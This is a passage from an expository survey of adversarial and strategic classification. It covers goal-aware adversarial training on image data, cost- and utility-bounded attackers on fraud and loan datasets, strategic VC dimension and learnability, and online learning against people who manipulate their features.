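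"Clean" error is error on unaltered inputs. The second inequality holds because a maximum over more goals is at least as large. The first requires that the attackers gain nothing from correct answers, since otherwise an attack might correct one of the classifier's mistakes. Loan applicants don't meet this condition, since qualified applicants correct the lender's mistakes at their own expense. The inequalities compare the best classifier for each kind of test, so they don't guarantee that a classifier trained against a small set of goals will have lower clean error than an adversarially trained one.

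Training follows the usual adversarial procedure, except that the simulated attack targets only the wrong answers that the attacker would value, given the image's true class. It raises the probability that the network assigns to the most likely of these answers.

If the set U is large, the defender looks for the most damaging matrix in it, which can be easier than the size of U suggests. Suppose each attacker wants exactly one wrong answer for each of the ten classes. There are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, such matrices, but the defender can handle each class's row separately and so has only nine targets to try for any image. For some sets, a single matrix covers all the others. For example, to defend against everyone who wants an animal to pass as a vehicle or a vehicle as an animal, the defender only needs to train against an attacker who values all such mistakes.

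### Results on images

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. In one setting, attackers want the classifier to confuse the two categories, such as by mistaking a dog for a truck, perhaps because that does the most harm. In the other, they want a mistake within the same category, such as a dog for a cat, perhaps because it is harder to notice. All of them can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, with no penalty for changes within that limit. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet18, a standard image network, after each kind of training.

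| Training | No attack | Attackers who want a change of category | Attackers who want a mistake within the category | Worst-case attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 67.4 | 49.6 | 45.5 |
| Strategic, against a change of category | 85.1 | 73.4 | – | 33.4 |
| Strategic, against a mistake within the category | 78.9 | – | 52.5 | 40.7 |

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images by 13.3 points, with no benefit if nobody attacks. A defender who correctly expects attackers to want a change of category regains 5.3 of those points and is also 6 points more accurate when they attack, but is 12.1 points less accurate against a worst-case attacker.

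Knowing that the attackers want a mistake within the category helped much less. Accuracy under attack rose by only 2.9 points, and accuracy on unaltered images did not improve (78.9% against 79.8%). Ehrenberg and colleagues observe that worst-case attacks tend to stay within a category anyway, presumably because making a dog look like a cat takes a smaller change than making it look like a truck. An attacker with this preference therefore behaves much like one who accepts any error, so the defender can safely ignore few attacks.

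This was the only one of the twelve main comparisons, across two sets of images and three kinds of network, in which adversarial training did better on unaltered images. But one of the other results depended on batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update. For ResNet18 on a collection of road signs, strategic training against mistakes within a category reached 92.0% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 90.9% for adversarial training, but the two used different batch sizes. With the batch size that suited adversarial training, strategic training reached only 87.6%.

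The benefit of strategic training also depends on how many mistakes the defender can rule out by knowing what attackers want. The CIFAR-100 image dataset has 100 classes in 20 categories of five, so attackers who want to change an image's predicted category would benefit from about 95% of possible mistakes. Strategic training against these attackers gave ResNet18 an accuracy of 26.2% under attack, compared with 25.6% for adversarial training. On VGG, another standard network, strategic training did slightly worse.

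At the other extreme, defenders know the single wrong answer that attackers want for each class, though few real defenders will know their opponents this well. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen targets. With this defence, ResNet18 averaged 76.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 68.6% for adversarial training. It also classified 90.6% of unaltered images correctly, slightly below the 93.1% of a network with no defence.

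### A wrong guess about the goal

The results for worst-case attackers give some idea of how much accuracy a defender loses by guessing the attacker's goal wrong. If only accuracy under attack matters, a defender who trains ResNet18 against a change of category gains 6 points when the guess is right and loses 12.1 when the attacker wants any error. Training this way is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being right is more than about two thirds. It also gives higher accuracy on unaltered images, which lowers that threshold, most of all for a system that is rarely attacked.

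A more hostile test used attackers who know which mistakes the defender chose to ignore and try to cause them. A VGG network trained against changes of category fell to 23.8% accuracy when attackers aimed for mistakes within the category, while an adversarially trained network kept 46.4%. The reverse mismatch did less harm: a network trained against mistakes within the category reached 48.5% when attackers wanted a change of category, compared with 56.8% for adversarial training. Networks with no defence got almost everything wrong, so training against one goal does give some protection against others. Ehrenberg and colleagues think that the directions in which different attacks push an image probably overlap.

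They also tried hedging, where the simulated attacker in training sometimes had a random goal instead of the expected one. When the expected goal was correct, strategic training still beat adversarial training even with random goals 80% of the time. When it was wrong and the real attacker had the most damaging alternative goal, more hedging helped, but even fully random goals gave less protection than adversarial training. Hedging worked better when the guess was only slightly wrong. In one case, the defender expected an attacker who was easy to resist but faced the worst of the attackers who wanted a change of category. Strategic training with random goals about 70% of the time did slightly better than adversarial training in that case.

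Past attacks can sometimes reveal what attackers want. In simulations on a network with no defence, the network's wrong answers were enough to identify every target, because the attacks succeeded. On an adversarially trained network many attacks fail, and when attackers had a single target for each class, the network's answers identified the target of only 54.2% of attacks. Comparing the actual pixel changes with those from simulated attacks on each possible target identified every target. But this comparison requires the original image, which a real victim often won't have. Relying on past attacks also assumes that future attackers will want the same things.

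A defender who can't guess what attackers want may still know which mistakes are the most damaging. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, used a similar matrix before Ehrenberg and colleagues did, but its entries measure the harm to whoever runs the classifier. For instance, classifying a malicious program as harmless is worse than the reverse. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) builds on this idea, but interprets an entry of zero as a mistake that attackers have no significant incentive to cause. Harm and incentive can differ, as when a lender loses business by rejecting a qualified applicant, which no applicant tries to bring about. The lender would guard against this mistake if its matrix measured harm, but not if it measured incentives.

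### Attackers with a price list

The attackers in these image experiments face no penalty for changes within the limit, so one who stands to gain a cent from a particular mistake attacks as hard as one who stands to gain a million dollars. Ehrenberg and colleagues point out that if an attacker values several mistakes differently, only the order of preference affects which attack he makes.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, again account for what changes cost the attacker. They study tabular data, in which each case is a row of dissimilar features such as income, email domain and type of payment card. For images, the limit on changes is supposed to keep the attack imperceptible. They argue that this makes little sense for a payment record, because nobody can say whether changing the device from an Android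 phone to an iPhone is perceptible, and a fraudster cares about the expense of the change, not whether it is perceptible.

They define two attackers. The cost-bounded attacker has the same budget ε for every case, and makes any change that produces the wrong answer as long as c(x, x') ≤ ε. The utility-bounded attacker wants a profit of at least τ on each attack:

g(x) − c(x, x') ≥ τ.

Here g(x) is the gain from a successful attack that starts from x. Rearranging gives c(x, x') ≤ g(x) − τ, so this attacker also has a budget, but it varies by case. If he is willing to break even (τ = 0), he will spend up to $200 to get a $200 payment through and up to $2,000 for a $2,000 payment. A strategic agent whose gains vary by case follows this break-even rule, except when cost and gain are exactly equal.

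To make the models concrete, Kireev and colleagues estimated prices for three public datasets, partly from what sellers charge on darknet markets.

| Dataset | Cases | The attacker's gain | Examples of assumed prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | more than 3,400 accounts, some run by bots | number of followers | $0.025 to change the number of likes per tweet |
| IEEECIS | about 600,000 payments, some fraudulent | amount of the payment | $0.10 for the device type, $0.20 for the email domain, $20 for the card type |
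| HomeCredit | 300,000 applications for home loans | amount of the loan | $10 for a phone number, $100 to transfer a car temporarily, $1,000 for a fake diploma |

The HomeCredit data also include credit scores, which applicants can raise by paying someone with a good record to share a credit account with them. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and halves the distance to the maximum score, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. They admit that the assumption isn't fully realistic, since only the credit agencies know exactly how they calculate scores.

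The attack changes one feature at a time, each time picking the change that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong answer per dollar. This doesn't always find the cheapest attack, but on TabNet, a neural network built for tabular data, its attacks cost only 3% more than the minimum on average. Against undefended models, the attacks on IEEECIS earned an average of about $10 to $125 each, depending on the model. On HomeCredit, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. That figure counts the whole loan as profit, which makes sense for someone who never intends to repay but greatly overstates what an ordinary borrower gains.

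### Matching the defence to the budget

The simplest defence is to ignore every feature that an attacker could change. It is completely safe against these attackers, so a more elaborate defence is worth having only if it is more accurate. On TwitterBot the simple defence has an accuracy of 77.3%, compared with 77.5% for a model that uses every feature, and Kireev and colleagues did not pursue a better defence there. It reduces accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on IEEECIS and from 68.0% to 55.6% on HomeCredit, where guessing would give about 50%. A better defence could therefore improve accuracy more on these two datasets than on TwitterBot.

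Their alternative is adversarial training that limits the attacker by a budget in dollars. Against cost-bounded attackers the defender uses the same ε for every case, and against utility-bounded ones it uses g(x) − τ, which puts most of the protection on the cases with the largest gains. Both versions worked when the defender's assumption was right. Cost-bounded attackers made substantial profits only if they spent more than the defender had planned for, as when the defender planned for a budget of $10 and the attacker had $1,000. On IEEECIS, utility-bounded attacks succeeded only if the attacker would accept a smaller profit than the defender had assumed. On HomeCredit, even a defence aimed only at attacks worth at least $1 million cut the success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

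Models trained against utility-bounded attackers were also more robust than undefended models against cost-bounded attackers on both datasets. Training against cost-bounded attackers protected less reliably against utility-bounded ones. It helped on IEEECIS, but with a budget of $30 it reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the changeable features would have been better. On HomeCredit it made little difference, and attackers' average profit rose against the model trained with a budget of $4,000.

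A uniform budget explains much of this weakness. An attacker seeking a loan of several hundred thousand dollars can justify spending far more than $4,000, so the defence does not adequately protect the applications that matter most. The increase in profit may also come partly from how Kireev and colleagues measure it. They average profit over successful attacks only, so a defence that blocks the less profitable attacks can raise the average while reducing the total. Either way, the number of blocked attacks would be a poor guide to the defender's losses.

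Kireev and colleagues conclude that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective should train against a utility-bounded attacker. This advice rests on two datasets with invented prices, and on the assumption that attackers can't change how much they gain. The researchers relaxed that assumption on the IEEECIS dataset by letting attackers increase the payment itself, at a cost of $1 per extra dollar. Utility-bounded training still beat having no defence, but the results were erratic, and some models trained to stop only very profitable attacks held up better than models trained to stop nearly all attacks.

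### Changes that an attacker can actually make

A model of an attacker's limits also has to exclude impossible changes. A borrower can't use a record in which the monthly instalment doesn't fit the size of the loan, because the lender would reject the form before it reached the model. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such rules affect results on financial data. One test attacked a neural network trained on loans from Lending Club, an American lending company, with changes up to a fixed limit. When the attack ignored the rules and invalid records were discarded afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When the attack kept the instalments consistent and altered only what a borrower controls, the average was 2,832.3 under the same limit. The low count was the result of a badly designed attack, and a lender who relied on it would have thought the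 model nearly immune.

On the IEEE-CIS payment data, which Kireev and colleagues also used, making the attack follow the rules again produced more valid attacks. Restricting it to features the attacker controls then removed many of them. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider separately whether a record is valid and whether the attacker can produce it. However, they limit the attack by distance in rescaled features, so a change that costs $20 and one that costs ten cents can count the same.

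Other work on tabular data varies in how closely its limits on attackers resemble real budgets. *CaFA* (2025) presents an attack that keeps records valid and minimises a cost based on how many features it changes and by how much. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of loans between individuals, uses standard attacks and acknowledges that they do not fully capture borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks. Its results are better evidence of how a model handles corrupted data than of how borrowers would behave.

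### What the defender has to estimate

All these defences need an estimate of the attacker's reach. Kireev and colleagues point out that bounds are enough. The defender needs a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a system that is robust at those costs is also robust against anyone who has to pay more. If the attacker wants a profit, the defender also needs an upper bound on the gain, because the attacker's reach grows with it. Kireev and colleagues call the need to estimate these quantities the main limitation of their work.

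Overestimating how much attackers will do is safe for a defender who only wants to keep them out, but it can harm honest people who are subject to the same rule. Suppose the lender in the running example cautiously assumes that applicants will pay for up to 3 points, when they will actually pay for only 2. It sets the cutoff at 9 instead of 8 and wrongly rejects the qualified applicants who start between 6 and 7.

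## Learning a classifier that anticipates manipulation

A lender who knows exactly how much applicants will manipulate their applications still has to learn from past records which of them repay. Algorithm 1 of Hardt and colleagues does this by finding a single cutoff, which is enough because the algorithm assumes separable costs. With other cost functions, the lender may need many more records, and some kinds of rule can't be learned from any number of records.

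### How many examples a class of rules needs

Learning theory starts from a class of rules the learner is willing to use, such as all cutoffs on a score. Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning requires a method that works for every distribution of cases. Given enough examples, the method must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is within ε of that of the best rule in the class. In the easier "realisable" case, some rule in the class makes no errors.

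The number of examples needed depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of rules, which is the size of the largest set of cases on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, a cutoff on a score can accept or reject any single applicant. But if two applicants score 3 and 5, no cutoff accepts the first and rejects the second. Cutoffs can't produce all four patterns for any other pair either, so their VC dimension is 1. For linear classifiers with m features, it is m + 1.

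If a class of classifiers can label a set of cases in every possible way, a perfect fit to those cases is no evidence that the chosen classifier will work on others. According to the review of the theory in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples required grows in proportion to that dimension. Halving the error tolerance ε takes about four times as many examples, or about twice as many in the realisable case, where some classifier in the class makes no errors.

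### Counting outcomes after people move

When people can change their features, the learner cares about the decisions they receive after doing so. Sundaram and colleagues therefore count patterns of final decisions. Each person has starting features x and a number r for how much they value acceptance. Each classifier in the class produces one pattern of acceptances and rejections after everyone in a group best-responds to it. The strategic VC dimension is the largest n for which the class can produce all 2ⁿ patterns on some group of n people.

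In the lending example, a cutoff of t approves everyone who starts above t − 2. The final decisions still follow a cutoff, so the strategic VC dimension is 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension.

Sundaram and colleagues prove that the learner needs at most a constant times

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, where d is the strategic VC dimension. The method is to simulate everyone's best response to each candidate classifier and choose the one with the fewest mistakes. The proof treats r as an extra feature, and treats a classifier together with people's responses to it as one ordinary classifier, so that the standard theory applies. The learner must know the cost function and must see each training example's original features and r. The result also assumes that moving never changes a person's true label. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing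 Objectives* (2026) shows that when people can really improve, a finite strategic VC dimension no longer guarantees that learning is possible.

The idea extends earlier work on worst-case attackers. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) replaces each classifier with a "corrupted" version. The corrupted version outputs +1 or −1 at x if the original classifier gives that output everywhere the attacker could move x. Otherwise it outputs a third value, which counts as wrong whatever the true label. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which these corrupted classifiers can produce every pattern of mistakes.

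For linear classifiers on m features and the usual distance limits, the adversarial VC dimension is m + 1, the same as with no attacker. The attacker raises the lowest error that any linear classifier can achieve, but the learner doesn't need more examples to guarantee an error close to that minimum. Cullina and colleagues also construct classes of classifiers for which the adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary one.

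Sundaram and colleagues show that the adversarial dimension is a special case of theirs, in which every r has the same size and only its sign varies. With a wider mix of preferences, people differ in their reach, which can produce more patterns. For some classes of rules that each accept a single point, the ordinary and adversarial dimensions are both 1 but the strategic dimension can be arbitrarily large. Linear classifiers avoid this problem if the cost is a norm (a standard measure of distance) of the change and everyone has the same norm. Their strategic dimension is then m + 1 for any bounded mix of preferences. If the norm can differ between people, the strategic dimension can be infinite even with two features.

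Under separable costs the strategic VC dimension is at most 2 for any class of classifiers, however complicated. Recall that such a cost has the form max{0, c₂(z) − c₁(x)} for a move from x to z. The bound follows in a few steps:

1. By the earlier cutoff argument, someone who wants acceptance gets it exactly when c₁(x) + r is greater than s, the lowest value of c₂ among the accepted points.
2. In the same way, someone who wants rejection gets it exactly when c₁(x) + |r| is greater than s', the lowest value of c₂ among the rejected points.
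3. Among any three people, at least two want the same decision. Of those two, the one with the higher total gets their wish whenever the other does.
4. No classifier can therefore grant the wish of the person with the lower total and refuse the other's. One of the eight patterns is always missing, so the dimension is at most 2.

If everyone wants acceptance, only the first step matters and the strategic dimension is at most 1. The argument fails if some people are indifferent (r = 0). They stay where they are, so the learner has to classify them with the original rules, and the strategic dimension is at least the ordinary VC dimension.

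### An easy class that becomes unlearnable

Without separable costs, learning can become impossible even with a single feature. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a class of VC dimension 1 on the number line, where everyone can move the same distance.

Their simplified version has a rule for every set S of whole numbers from 1 to n. The rule for S accepts only a few isolated points, one just above each whole number in S. The distance above it is a decimal that encodes S, with a 1 in the first decimal place if S contains 1, a 1 in the second if S contains 2, and so on. People can move up to 1/3. With n = 2 there are four rules, and two people starting at 1⅓ and 2⅓ can end up with every pattern:

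| S | Points the rule accepts | Person at 1⅓ | Person at 2⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | none | rejected | rejected |
| {1} | 1.1 | moves to 1.1, accepted | rejected |
| {2} | 2.01 | rejected | moves to 2.01, accepted |
| {1, 2} | 1.11 and 2.11 | moves to 1.11, accepted | moves to 2.11, accepted |

If nobody moves, the class has VC dimension 1, because no two rules accept the same point. Producing every pattern on two points would require one rule that accepts both and another that accepts only the first. Once people can move, the four rules produce all four patterns on two points, and the corresponding rules for n whole numbers produce all 2ⁿ.

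Suppose n is 1,000 and any subset of the 1,000 starting points may belong to qualified people. Some rule in the class classifies everyone correctly, but a lender who has seen applicants from 100 of the starting points can only guess about the other 900. Filmus and colleagues extend the construction to a single class whose dimension is infinite for every distance people might be able to move.

These rules are strange, since no real lender would accept a score of 1.11 and reject 1.1. But the example shows that a simple class combined with a simple limit on movement is not always learnable.

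### Structure that restores learnability

Two kinds of restriction make such theorems true. One limits how many other records each person can change theirs to. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, represent the possible changes as a "manipulation graph", in which each node is a record and an arrow leads from x to x' if a person with record x can change it to x'. They assume that at most k arrows leave any node. If the original class has VC dimension d, the strategic dimension is then at most about d log k.

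The logarithm comes from a counting argument. If each person has at most k possible moves, n people can reach at most n(k + 1) records, including the ones where they start. A class of VC dimension d can label that many records in at most (en(k + 1)/d)ᵈ ways, where e is about 2.718, and these labels determine who is accepted. For all 2ⁿ patterns of acceptance and rejection to occur, 2ⁿ can't exceed this number, so n can be at most a constant multiple of d log k. Raising k from 10 to 1,000 only triples log k. But in the construction of Filmus and colleagues, a person can move to any of infinitely many points, so k is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Cohen and colleagues prove that some limit on k is necessary, because without one even extremely simple classes can become unlearnable.

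The other restriction allows infinitely many moves but limits the form of the rules and moves. Filmus and colleagues require that one fixed formula with p adjustable numbers describes all the rules in the class, and that another formula describes who can move where. The formulas can use arithmetic, exponentials, comparisons and the phrases "there exists" and "for all". Linear classifiers, decision trees and neural networks with common designs meet this condition, as do ordinary distance limits on moves, such as "the squared differences between x and x' add up to at most 1".

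The condition helps because a person at x ends up accepted exactly when

there exists x' such that x' is within reach of x and the rule accepts x'.

This is another formula of the same kind, with the same p adjustable numbers. An earlier theorem of Johnson and Laskowski implies that rules of this kind can produce at most a constant times nᵖ patterns on n people. For large n this is smaller than 2ⁿ, so the strategic VC dimension is finite. No single formula of this kind can describe the whole unlearnable class, because the class would then be learnable.

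People can also differ in how far they can change their features, as long as one formula describes the differences. In one example from Filmus and colleagues, the second feature represents a person's resources and determines how far that person can move, and linear classifiers remain learnable. Sundaram and colleagues found an unlearnable case with two features, but it required a separately designed cost function for each person.

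Nobody has calculated the constant in the general theorem, because the proof shows only that one exists. Formulas without exponentials or quantifiers have an explicit bound on the dimension, but it grows with the square of p. For a neural network with a million parameters, the bound would be on the order of a trillion or more, too large to guide how many examples to collect. The general theorem also does not cover limits on movement that oscillate forever, as a sine wave does.

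### Why worst-case learning can succeed where strategic learning fails

Learning against a worst-case attacker is in one respect easier than learning against strategic agents. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that every class with finite VC dimension is learnable under worst-case attack, whatever changes the attacker can make. The learner may have to be "improper", meaning that it returns a classifier from outside the class, because for some classes every method that returns a member of the class fails, including choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes under attack on the training data.

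A construction by Filmus and colleagues, which adapts an idea from this work, helps show why. Let n be 100, and keep only the rules whose S contains exactly 50 numbers. Suppose every applicant is unqualified and starts 1/3 above one of a fixed set of 50 whole numbers. One rule, whose accepted points all lie near the other 50, rejects them all. A lender who has seen only a few applicants can't tell which rule that is, and almost any other rule in the class accepts some of them. But the rule "reject everyone", which isn't in the class, makes no mistakes.

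Using a classifier from outside the class doesn't help if the applicants include qualified people at arbitrary starting points. The strategic lender is then trying to match a rule that classifies everyone correctly only because the qualified people move to points it accepts. Whatever classifier the lender used, it would have to learn the right decision for each starting point separately.

A worst-case attacker can leave a qualified applicant at 1⅓, where every rule in the class rejects, so no rule can get that applicant right. PAC learning only requires the learner to come close to the best rule in the class, which may do poorly under attack. The theorem of Montasser and colleagues therefore doesn't imply that strategic learning is possible, and a lender could meet its guarantee with a classifier that makes many mistakes.

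Their method sometimes needs a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), which includes the same result, notes that earlier methods relied on every rule in the class performing about as well on new cases as on the training data. That can fail under attack, so the 2019 proof needed a different approach. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) claims that the number of examples need only grow linearly with the VC dimension.

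### Why ordinary regret misleads

The results so far mostly assume a batch of past cases with unaltered features. Many lenders and email providers instead decide on one case at a time, see only the features people chose to present, and update their rules as they go. The usual measure of success in this "online" setting is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule on the same data.

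This comparison is misleading if the data would have been different under another rule. Suppose the lender in the running example has 100 applicants and uses a cutoff of 7. The 20 applicants who start between 5 and 7 all present a score of 7. Half of them are unqualified, so the lender makes 10 mistakes. No other cutoff does better on the scores presented, because a lower one still accepts the 10 unqualified applicants at 7 and a higher one rejects the 10 qualified applicants there instead. The lender's ordinary regret is zero, yet a cutoff of 8 would have led to no mistakes.

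Minimizing ordinary regret can also lead to a change that achieves almost nothing. With a cutoff of 6, the lender makes 20 mistakes, all on applicants who present a score of exactly 6. A cutoff of 6.1 would have produced only one mistake on the scores presented. But if the lender had announced 6.1, the applicants would have moved to 6.1, and the lender would have made 19 mistakes.

Stackelberg regret, as Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, define it, lets people respond to the alternative rule too:

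Σₜ loss(hₜ, what person t presents to hₜ) − min over h of Σₜ loss(h, what person t would have presented to h).

It is 10 in the first example and 20 in the second. The difficulty is that the learner never sees the features in the second sum, because it never announced those rules to those people.

### Learning without knowing the costs

Dong and colleagues study a learner who knows neither people's true features nor their cost functions, which can differ from person to person. An adversary may choose the whole sequence of people in advance. In each round the learner announces a linear classifier with weights β, one person responds, and the learner sees the resulting features and then the true label. Only people with negative labels alter their features. This assumption suits spam filtering, where Dong and colleagues wanted a filter that works even if honest senders don't rewrite their mail.

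One model replaces the strategic agent's fixed gain with a reward that rises with the classifier's score, so a spammer keeps improving his message even after it passes the filter. If the cost is half the squared distance moved, he changes his message's features from x to x + β, where β is the classifier's weight vector, and his score rises from ⟨x, β⟩ to ⟨x, β⟩ + ‖β‖². The learner's loss is then a convex function of β, so a step-by-step search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The same holds for a broad family of costs that grow faster than distance. If the cost is proportional to distance, the spammer either stays put or has no best response because moving further always increases his net reward.

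The learner adjusts β slightly after each round to reduce its loss. When the sender is honest, the learner can calculate exactly how a different β would have changed that loss, because the message would have been the same. A spammer's message would have been different, so the learner adds a small random change to β in each round and uses the resulting loss to estimate which direction would lower it.

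If nobody is strategic, the regret after T rounds is at most of order √T. If a fixed share of people are strategic, it is at most of order √m · T^(3/4), where m is the number of features. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero in both cases, but halving its bound takes four times as many rounds in the first case and 16 times as many in the second. Dong and colleagues measure loss with the smooth functions used to train classifiers, so the bounds don't directly measure mistakes.

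### Counting mistakes on a known graph

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) drops the assumptions of linear classifiers and convexity. The learner chooses among N rules of any kind. It does know the manipulation graph, in which each record has at most k possible moves, but it still sees only the record each person presents. An opponent chooses the people the learner must classify.

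In ordinary online learning, if one of the rules is perfect, the learner can follow the majority vote of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Each mistake the learner makes eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,000 rules it makes fewer than 10 mistakes. With strategic agents, this method can fail in every round. Suppose an applicant with a basic record can obtain any one of k certificates, where k is at least three, and each certificate has one rule that accepts only its holders. Each certificate gets only one vote, so the majority vote accepts no one. A qualified applicant with a basic record therefore has no reason to get a certificate, and the lender wrongly rejects her. The lender can't eliminate any rule, because under any single rule she would have obtained the right certificate and been accepted. The same thing happens with the next such applicant.

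Ahmadi and colleagues fix this by accepting a record if at least a fraction 1/(k + 2) of the remaining rules accept it. There are two kinds of mistake:

- If the learner wrongly accepts someone, it eliminates every rule that accepts the record presented. By construction these make up at least 1/(k + 2) of the remaining rules.
- If it wrongly rejects someone, that person had no accepted record within reach and so didn't move. Each of the k + 1 or fewer records available to them had the support of fewer than 1/(k + 2) of the rules. At least 1/(k + 2) of the rules must therefore reject all of these records, and the learner eliminates those.

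The perfect rule is never eliminated, so the learner makes at most (k + 2) ln N mistakes. With k = 10 possible moves and N = 1,000 rules, the limit is 82. Any learner who doesn't randomise must make at least k − 1 mistakes on some graph. If no rule is perfect, such a learner may have to make k times as many mistakes as the best rule, so its average regret need not shrink.

Some of this difficulty comes from having to choose a rule before seeing the applicant. Cohen and colleagues measure a class of rules by its Littlestone dimension L, the number of mistakes an ordinary online learner can be forced to make when some rule in the class is perfect. A lender who sees each applicant's true features before choosing a rule makes on the order of L log k mistakes. A lender who sees them only afterwards and doesn't randomise makes about L × k, up to logarithmic factors. These results don't cover cutoffs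 on a continuous score, which have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can always choose another score in the range where the learner is still unsure.

### What randomising changes

A learner can also draw a rule at random in each round. Ahmadi and colleagues found that this helps if people see the drawn rule before they respond. The regret over T rounds is then at most of order T^(3/4), even against an opponent who adapts to the learner. Their method occasionally accepts everyone, so that nobody has a reason to change their features. In those rounds the learner sees true features and can work out how every rule would have performed. If people see only the probabilities, the learner may still make a multiple of the best rule's mistakes.

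In the certificate example, a learner who announces a randomly chosen rule always accepts the qualified applicant. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) shows that this advantage doesn't last on every graph. In its construction, each rule again accepts one particular record, but an unqualified applicant can reach all but one of these records. Only the rule for that record rejects the applicant, so a randomly chosen rule is nearly always wrong. After more than about Lk² rounds, the learner may have made on the order of Lk mistakes, as a learner who doesn't randomise would. In shorter sequences, the paper's randomised method can do better than the best known bound for learners who don't randomise.

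When no rule is perfect, they do find a large improvement, with regret of order √(T log N), the best rate in ordinary online learning. Ignoring constants, this is about 260 for 10,000 applicants and 1,000 rules, compared with about 2,000 under the earlier bound. The improvement comes from information that the earlier method discarded. People change their features only to gain acceptance, so anyone the learner rejects must have presented their true features. Every rejection therefore shows how all the rules would have treated that person.

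The method is improper because it still needs the rule that accepts everyone. Hutton and colleagues prove that a learner who uses only the N given rules can't reach the same rate unless the sequence is very long. In the example with 10,000 applicants, their method announces that it will accept everyone in about 260 rounds, or 2.6%. An email provider could perhaps tolerate that much spam, but a lender would have to lend to anyone who applied in those rounds.

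All these graph results depend on the learner knowing which moves are possible. If the learner instead has a finite list of candidate graphs and sees people's features before and after they move, Cohen and colleagues show that the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list, plus a term of order L × k log k. But Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier result that when the manipulation structure is unknown, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to N, which is little better than trying the rules one after another.

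## Manipulation-proof classifiers and their burden on honest people

The lender's cutoff of 8 makes no errors, but a fifth of all applicants pay to raise their scores under it. The cutoff is manipulation-proof if that only requires correct decisions. A stricter standard requires that no one gain by raising their score, and the cutoff fails it because applicants who start between 6 and 8 do gain. The two standards can call for very different classifiers. Under a rule that meets only the looser standard, some people still pay for higher scores, and in the lender's case all of them are qualified.

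### Rules that leave nothing to gain

Economists call a rule incentive compatible when nobody can do better by misrepresenting themselves than by telling the truth. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, give the condition for classifiers. They write x₁ → x₂ when x₂ is within reach of a person who starts at x₁, as in a manipulation graph. With f(x) = 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a classifier f is incentive compatible if, for every x₁ and x₂,

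x₁ → x₂ implies f(x₁) ≥ f(x₂).

A classifier that accepts some record must therefore also accept everyone who could imitate it.

Their opening example is a financial institution that chooses customers by their savings, which they prove with a bank statement. A customer can hide money by moving it to another account before the statement date, but she can't show money she doesn't have. If the product is a loan for people with savings to use as collateral, a minimum balance is incentive compatible, because hiding money can only hurt a customer's chances. If the product is meant for people with low savings, rich customers can imitate poor ones. An incentive-compatible rule that accepts a poor customer must then accept every richer one, so the bank statement can't be used to screen out rich customers.

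Another of their examples, with three possible records, shows how the two standards differ. Half the population has record x₁ and is unqualified, the other half has record x₂ and is qualified, and nobody starts at x₃. People at x₁ can move to x₂, and people at x₂ can move to x₃, but nobody can get from x₁ to x₃. A classifier that accepts only x₃ makes no errors, because the qualified half moves there and the unqualified half can't. But it isn't incentive compatible, because the qualified people gain by moving. An incentive-compatible classifier that accepts x₂ must also accept x₁, so any incentive-compatible classifier either accepts the unqualified half or rejects the qualified half, and its error rate is at least 50%.

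The result is nearly as bad in the lending example. If an incentive-compatible lender accepts applicants with a given score, it must also accept everyone who starts less than 2 points below that score, then everyone less than 2 points below them, and so on down to zero. Its best option is to reject everyone, which is wrong for the 40% who are qualified.

Zhang and Conitzer show that the decisions of any given classifier can be matched by a manipulation-proof one exactly when moves are transitive, meaning that anyone who can pass for B can also pass for everyone B can pass for. With transitive moves, any classifier can be replaced with one that directly accepts everyone who could have got in, with or without moving. A person who can imitate one of these people could also have made that person's move, so the new classifier already accepts them. Nobody gains by moving, and the decisions stay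 the same. If moves aren't transitive, this replacement fails for some classifier.

Hiding money is transitive, because someone who can hide $100 and then another $100 can hide $200. Buying points for a loan worth 2 isn't transitive, because an applicant will pay for a move of 1.5 points but not for two such moves, or 3 points in total. This spending limit lets the lender sort applicants perfectly, but it also means that no good rule leaves everyone content to tell the truth.

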